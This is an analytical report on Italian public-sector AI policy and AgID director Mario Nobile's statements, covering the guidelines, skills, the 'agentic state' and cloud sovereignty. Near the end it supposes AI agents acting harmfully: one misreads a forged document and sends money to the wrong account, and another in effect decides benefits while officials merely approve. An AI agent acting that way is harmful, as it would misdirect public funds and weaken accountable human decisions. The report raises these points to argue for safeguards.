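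Staffing may be the harder problem. The AI Act requires governments to give their authorities enough money and qualified staff. The Italian government's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), the financial report on the draft decree, states that the authorities must do the new work with the staff and funds they already have. Yet AgID has "persistent" staff shortages, according to the explanatory report on the same draft.

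As a partial remedy, the government let AgID keep all the money from its fines, to be spent first on its work under the decree. This gives the agency a financial reason to fine certifiers, although the sums are likely to be small and irregular. AgID needs trained assessors before it can designate a notified body, and it can fine that body only after designating it.

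## Skills, guidelines, sovereignty and AI agents in public administration, 2024 to November 2026

In his 2024 Ecoscienza article *L'intelligenza artificiale per il sistema Italia*, Nobile wrote that skills were one of the areas where Italy had to work hardest to catch up with the most advanced countries. He cited a figure from the statistics office Istat that only 45.9% of adults had adequate digital skills in 2023. He returned to the subject in November 2026 in connection with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps instead of only answering questions. Skills are the AI theme he has repeated most clearly. He has said very little about technological sovereignty.

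### Skills for the public and for officials

In his 2024 article, Nobile argued that Italy should invest in highly specialised staff to produce and manage technology, and in quicker training to help people of all ages and backgrounds understand the technology they used. The Istat figure supports the second point better than the first. It covers general digital skills and suggests they are weak, but it doesn't show how many people can use AI well. The EU wants 80% of adults to have at least basic digital skills by 2030.

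AgID's own training has mostly reached people at work rather than the wider population that Nobile had in mind in 2024. By December 2024 it had run 238 remote sessions on making websites and apps accessible to people with disabilities, against the recovery plan's target of 120 by June 2025. Key4biz reported that the AgID Academy, a digital school for public administration, opened on 6 May 2025. It is unclear how many officials the academy has since trained in AI.

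On 26 November 2026 Nobile spoke in Rome at "Digitale, la trasformazione accelera", an event on AI organised by the news agency Adnkronos. He said that six months earlier people had been talking about chatbots and now they were talking about agents. He argued that the contest is between people who can use these technologies and people who can't, rather than between humans and machines (Zazoom's *Ai Nobile Agid* (2026)).

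This common argument assumes that the job survives. If an agent can process a whole class of applications, an office may need fewer clerks, however well they use it. Nobile's emphasis had also changed. In 2024 he presented skills mainly as a way for ordinary people to understand what they were using, and in 2026 as an advantage that some people have over others. The 2026 remark is only a few sentences long, so he may not have meant to change his position.

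### AI use in public offices

In his article, Nobile also announced a detailed survey of AI projects in public administration. AgID had already collected good examples from some offices and shared them with Italy's other 23,000 or so administrations. The new survey would cover projects in use and in development, so that offices could copy the successes and avoid the failures. AgID's 2025 survey of central administrations, which covered 120 projects, appears to be the result.

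The survey is a poor test of Nobile's statements about skills. A count of projects does not show how many employees can use the systems, and ministries and national agencies have more money and specialists than small municipalities.

*AI e PA* (2026), a broader report from IFEL, the local-finance foundation of Italy's municipalities, gives what it calls the first systematic picture of AI in public administration. It describes real progress towards the EU's digital targets but a remaining gap, with weak points that include specialist roles, procurement and the measurement of impact. This partly supports Nobile, since a lack of specialists is a lack of skills. But offices with these problems need buyers who can write a good AI contract and analysts who can tell whether a system works, and teaching every employee to use a chatbot would not provide them.

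Many offices also have more basic problems. The association of small municipalities told an inquiry by a committee of both houses of Parliament that its members often have to upload the same documents to different portals. Oracle Italia told the inquiry that public offices were adopting digital technology slowly overall, despite some excellent cases. Oracle sells such technology, but the municipalities' complaint is consistent with its account. Both statements are in the inquiry's record, the Commissione parlamentare per la semplificazione's *Indagine conoscitiva in materia di semplificazione e digitalizzazione delle procedure amministrative* (2025).

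### The guidelines on adopting AI

AgID held a public consultation on its draft guidelines from February to March 2025. *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA, ecco le linee guida AgID* (Maci, 2026) reports that AgID issued the final text through Determination no. 169 of 9 November 2026. AgID's English news page gives the same date, written month first as "11/09/2026".

The guidelines therefore took almost 21 months to go from draft to final text. Nobile had complained that the EU regulates AI too slowly, and his own agency was not quick either. The delay was partly excusable because Parliament passed Law 132/2025 and the EU amended the AI Act in the meantime. But public offices were already launching AI projects during those months, with only a draft to follow.

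The final text covers governance, data quality and cybersecurity. It also requires offices to classify risks, keep decisions in the hands of the administration and train all employees, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA le Linee guida AgID* (2026). La Tecnica della Scuola's *Intelligenza artificiale nelle PA. Pubblicate le Linee guida AgID* notes that the text applies to schools too.

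The fullest account of the organisational duties is *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA* (2026), an analysis in the trade publication CorCom. Its author, Cinzia Sapia, runs the Italian public administration and healthcare business of Minsait, a technology supplier. According to Sapia, every public body must have an AI strategy consistent with its plan of activities and organisation (PIAO). The body's digital transition officer, a post Italian law already requires, coordinates the strategy.

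A municipality that wanted AI to sort building permit applications and flag missing documents, for example, would first include this use in its strategy and classify the risk. A system that only flags missing documents is less dangerous than one that recommends refusals. The municipality would then check that its planning records are accurate enough, secure the system and train the staff who handle permits. The digital transition officer would coordinate this work, but the official who grants or refuses a permit would still be responsible for the decision.

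To measure results, the guidelines use the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle and refer to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The municipality would set a goal, such as halving the time needed to find incomplete applications, run the system, compare the result with the goal and correct what went wrong. An organisation can follow the standard and still have a system that performs badly. Offices may also choose easy goals if they set their own.

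The AI guidelines probably bind public offices, at least where they set out duties and not just advice. Under article 71 of the Digital Administration Code, AgID adopts technical rules for applying the code after a public consultation, and Italian administrative law treats these rules as binding. The consultation on the guidelines fits that procedure. AgID can also penalise breaches of the code, but enforcing the guidelines across thousands of municipalities and schools would be hard for an agency of its size. Most offices will probably encounter them first through their own plans and contracts.

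### AI in the Three-Year Plan

AgID first included a section on AI in the 2024–2026 edition of the Three-Year Plan. Nobile described it in Ecoscienza as a set of general principles for each administration to adapt. The 2026 update, the last for this edition, is on Docs Italia, the government's publishing platform. The plan has guided public offices' IT planning since its first edition, which covered 2017 to 2019.

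The plan's AI tasks are for AgID to write the three sets of guidelines that the national strategy called for, and for administrations to use them in projects. The November text completes the guidelines on adoption. AgID places AI in the same part of the plan as data governance and data exchange between systems, which makes sense because an AI system that works across several offices needs records they can all read.

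Progress toward AgID's targets for new AI projects in 2025 and 2026 is easy to count, but the targets reward starting a project more than finishing one. The 2025 survey can't show whether AgID met the first target, because it covered only central administrations and included systems already in use. A better target would count projects that had shortened a procedure or reduced errors, which would require the kind of measurement that IFEL found lacking.

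### The "agentic state"

At the same event in November 2026, Nobile described an "agentic state" as "a state that does something before you ask for it". He said this means connecting services in practice, and that "we are already testing agents", according to Zazoom's *Nobile Agid* (2026). Pulcini's *Nobile (Agid)* (2026) summarised the idea as a state that anticipates people's needs instead of only responding to requests.

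Nobile was repeating a government theme when he used the term. A month earlier, on 27 October, Butti had presented a new digital assistant, Arianna, as the direction in which the government was working "with the agentic state" (Adnkronos' *Butti* (2026)).

He did not make clear which tests he meant, or whether AgID was running them. He may have meant a trial run by another part of government. In September the minister for public administration, Paolo Zangrillo, began a trial of Agorà, an agentic AI system for the recruitment, training and careers of public employees, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Zangrillo* (2026). If Agorà ranks or assesses job candidates, it will probably count as high-risk under the AI Act.

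Nobile has also been optimistic about the services that agents would use. According to a title listed on Zazoom, he cited the World Economic Forum in an interview at the Digital Innovation Forum for the claim that Italy's public services are already prepared for AI agents. The consumer association Codacons was less positive, complaining to the parliamentary inquiry that administrations were still largely not exchanging information in practice, although doing so had become the general rule. Some national services may well be ready while many local ones are not.

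Article 14 of Law 132/2025 limits what an agent may do. Public offices may use AI to work faster and improve services, but only to support their decisions. A person keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the result. People affected must be able to find out how the AI works, and offices must keep track of its use. The article also requires training, but gives offices no extra money for it.

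Much of the agentic state is compatible with this. An agent could remind a parent about a school deadline or fill in a form without deciding anything about the parent's rights. But if an agent grants or refuses benefits and an official merely approves the day's list, the official is formally responsible but hardly decides anything.

AgID's security team, CERT-AgID, analysed AI agents in November 2025, a year before Nobile's speech. According to AgID, the team argued that prevention was the only way to manage them in an informed way. Prevention matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent can act. A chatbot that misreads a forged document gives a wrong answer, but an agent with access to a payment system could send money to the wrong account before anyone notices. An office can reduce this risk by giving the agent read-only access and requiring human approval for payments,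 although each approval makes the service less automatic.

### A benefit without an application

Estonia already pays family benefits in the way Nobile's phrase suggests. When a newborn is entered in the population register, the relevant offices receive the information through X-Road, the country's data exchange system. The benefit then starts without an application, and the social insurance authority informs the parents electronically. A delegation from the parliamentary committee learned about the scheme in Tallinn in June 2025. Commissione parlamentare per la semplificazione adds that Estonia's proactive services require people's explicit consent to this use of their data, and that the broader system of services based on life events is still under study.

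Italy could try the same with its universal child allowance, for which parents apply to the social security institute, INPS. The process might work like this:

1. **Data.** The municipality registers the birth in the national population register, and INPS receives the news through the national data platform. INPS also needs the parents' identities, a bank account and the indicator of household means that determines the amount. Some families will not have an up-to-date indicator, and the registers may not show how separated parents share custody.
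2. **Decision.** In a simple case, ordinary software can apply the legal formula. An AI agent might help with harder cases, for example by finding a missing document or noticing that two records disagree. Under article 14, an official must then make the decision and be able to reject the agent's suggestion.
3. **Appeal.** INPS tells the parents the amount, the data it used and the office responsible. If the income figure is wrong, they can ask INPS to correct it and then appeal.

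Families that the system misses would be worse off. A parent who applies and is refused can challenge the decision, but one whom the system never identifies may receive neither a payment nor a refusal, and may not know that anything is missing. INPS would therefore have to keep the ordinary application open. It would also need a fair rule for overpayments, since it might reclaim money from people who never asked for it.

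Most of this example needs no AI. Estonia's benefit depends on connected registers and clear legal rules, and Italy's registers are only partly connected. By 11 December 2024, 7,455 public administrations had joined the national data platform, including 6,601 municipalities. The total is about a third of the 23,000 administrations that Nobile mentioned in Ecoscienza, although many of the others may have little data to share. After joining, an office must still publish data that others can use.

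Sabino Cassese, a former constitutional judge, warned the committee about a mistake from the 1970s, when the state automated existing procedures instead of redesigning them. An agent that fills in ten redundant forms would repeat that mistake. Maria Agostina Cabiddu, a professor of public law, noted that Italy's 1990 law on administrative procedure has only one article explicitly about digital tools. She wanted Parliament to reform it.

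Automatic benefits would help people with weak digital skills most, since they would no longer need to find and complete an online form. But they would also find it hardest to spot an error or contest a decision. In Estonia, trained staff at public libraries help people use online services. Italy would need something similar if an agentic state is to serve the half of adults with weak digital skills in Nobile's Istat figure.

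In 2024 Nobile wrote that people didn't need to know an algorithm in detail, but that it had to be possible to trace how specific inputs led to specific outputs, especially in sensitive fields such as health. He supported control and accountability mechanisms like those in the Council of Europe's convention on AI. This position is more demanding than his 2026 description of the agentic state, and more useful to a family dealing with a wrong payment.

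### Cloud, data and foreign suppliers

Nobile's clearest statement related to sovereignty is also in Ecoscienza. He wrote that Italy could not be only a country of "big consumers of AI" and had to be able to build its own applications quickly. He described AI as a market in which the first companies to enter take the largest share, and he welcomed the EU's plan to open its supercomputers to start-ups, industry and researchers. His argument was about industry and competitiveness, and he did not call for public offices to avoid foreign suppliers or keep all their data in Italy.

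In 2024 AgID moved to the Polo Strategico Nazionale (PSN), the national cloud for public administration, and Nobile said that its data would be safe there, according to a Key4biz headline. AgID's news page illustrated the move with a picture of him and the PSN's chief executive, Emanuele Iannetti (AgID's *Polyfill.io*). His comment, made while announcing his own agency's move, was about security and does not show what he thinks about relying on American cloud companies.

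He had a good opportunity to say more when the parliamentary committee heard him on 12 December 2024. The written memorandum for the hearing, *Audizione dell'Ing. Mario Nobile, Direttore Generale dell'Agenzia per l'Italia digitale* (2024), is on AgID's letterhead and presents the agency's position. It covers data exchange, digital identity, monitoring, accessibility and possible changes to the Digital Administration Code, but not the cloud, foreign suppliers or AI. The committee had asked mainly about other matters, so the omission does not prove indifference.

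The committee discussed the national cloud on 8 October 2025. Antonino Iaria, a deputy from the opposition Five Star Movement, criticised the PSN's delays and inefficiencies and said that Italy made too little use of open-source software. He asked the committee to state that the PSN was still far from providing the functions and coverage set out in the Three-Year Plan. He added in his amendment that Italy needed to overcome these problems to have a unified and secure infrastructure that could guarantee technological sovereignty. Andrea Casu of the Democratic Party wanted Italian data-exchange projects to follow the European model, partly to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty.

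The chair, Francesco Saverio Romano, noted that all the groups agreed to these additions, and the committee approved the final document unanimously. The governing parties therefore also supported the criticism of the PSN. The criticism is relevant to Nobile's work because AgID prepares the Three-Year Plan, but AgID does not run the cloud, and the committee did not blame him for the delays.

The government has gone further than Nobile on sovereignty. Law 132/2025 lets public buyers favour AI suppliers that keep strategic data in Italy, and Butti has set out a policy on data centres. Nobile may agree with both, but in his known statements he says only that he wants Italy to build AI applications and that he trusts the national cloud with his agency's data.
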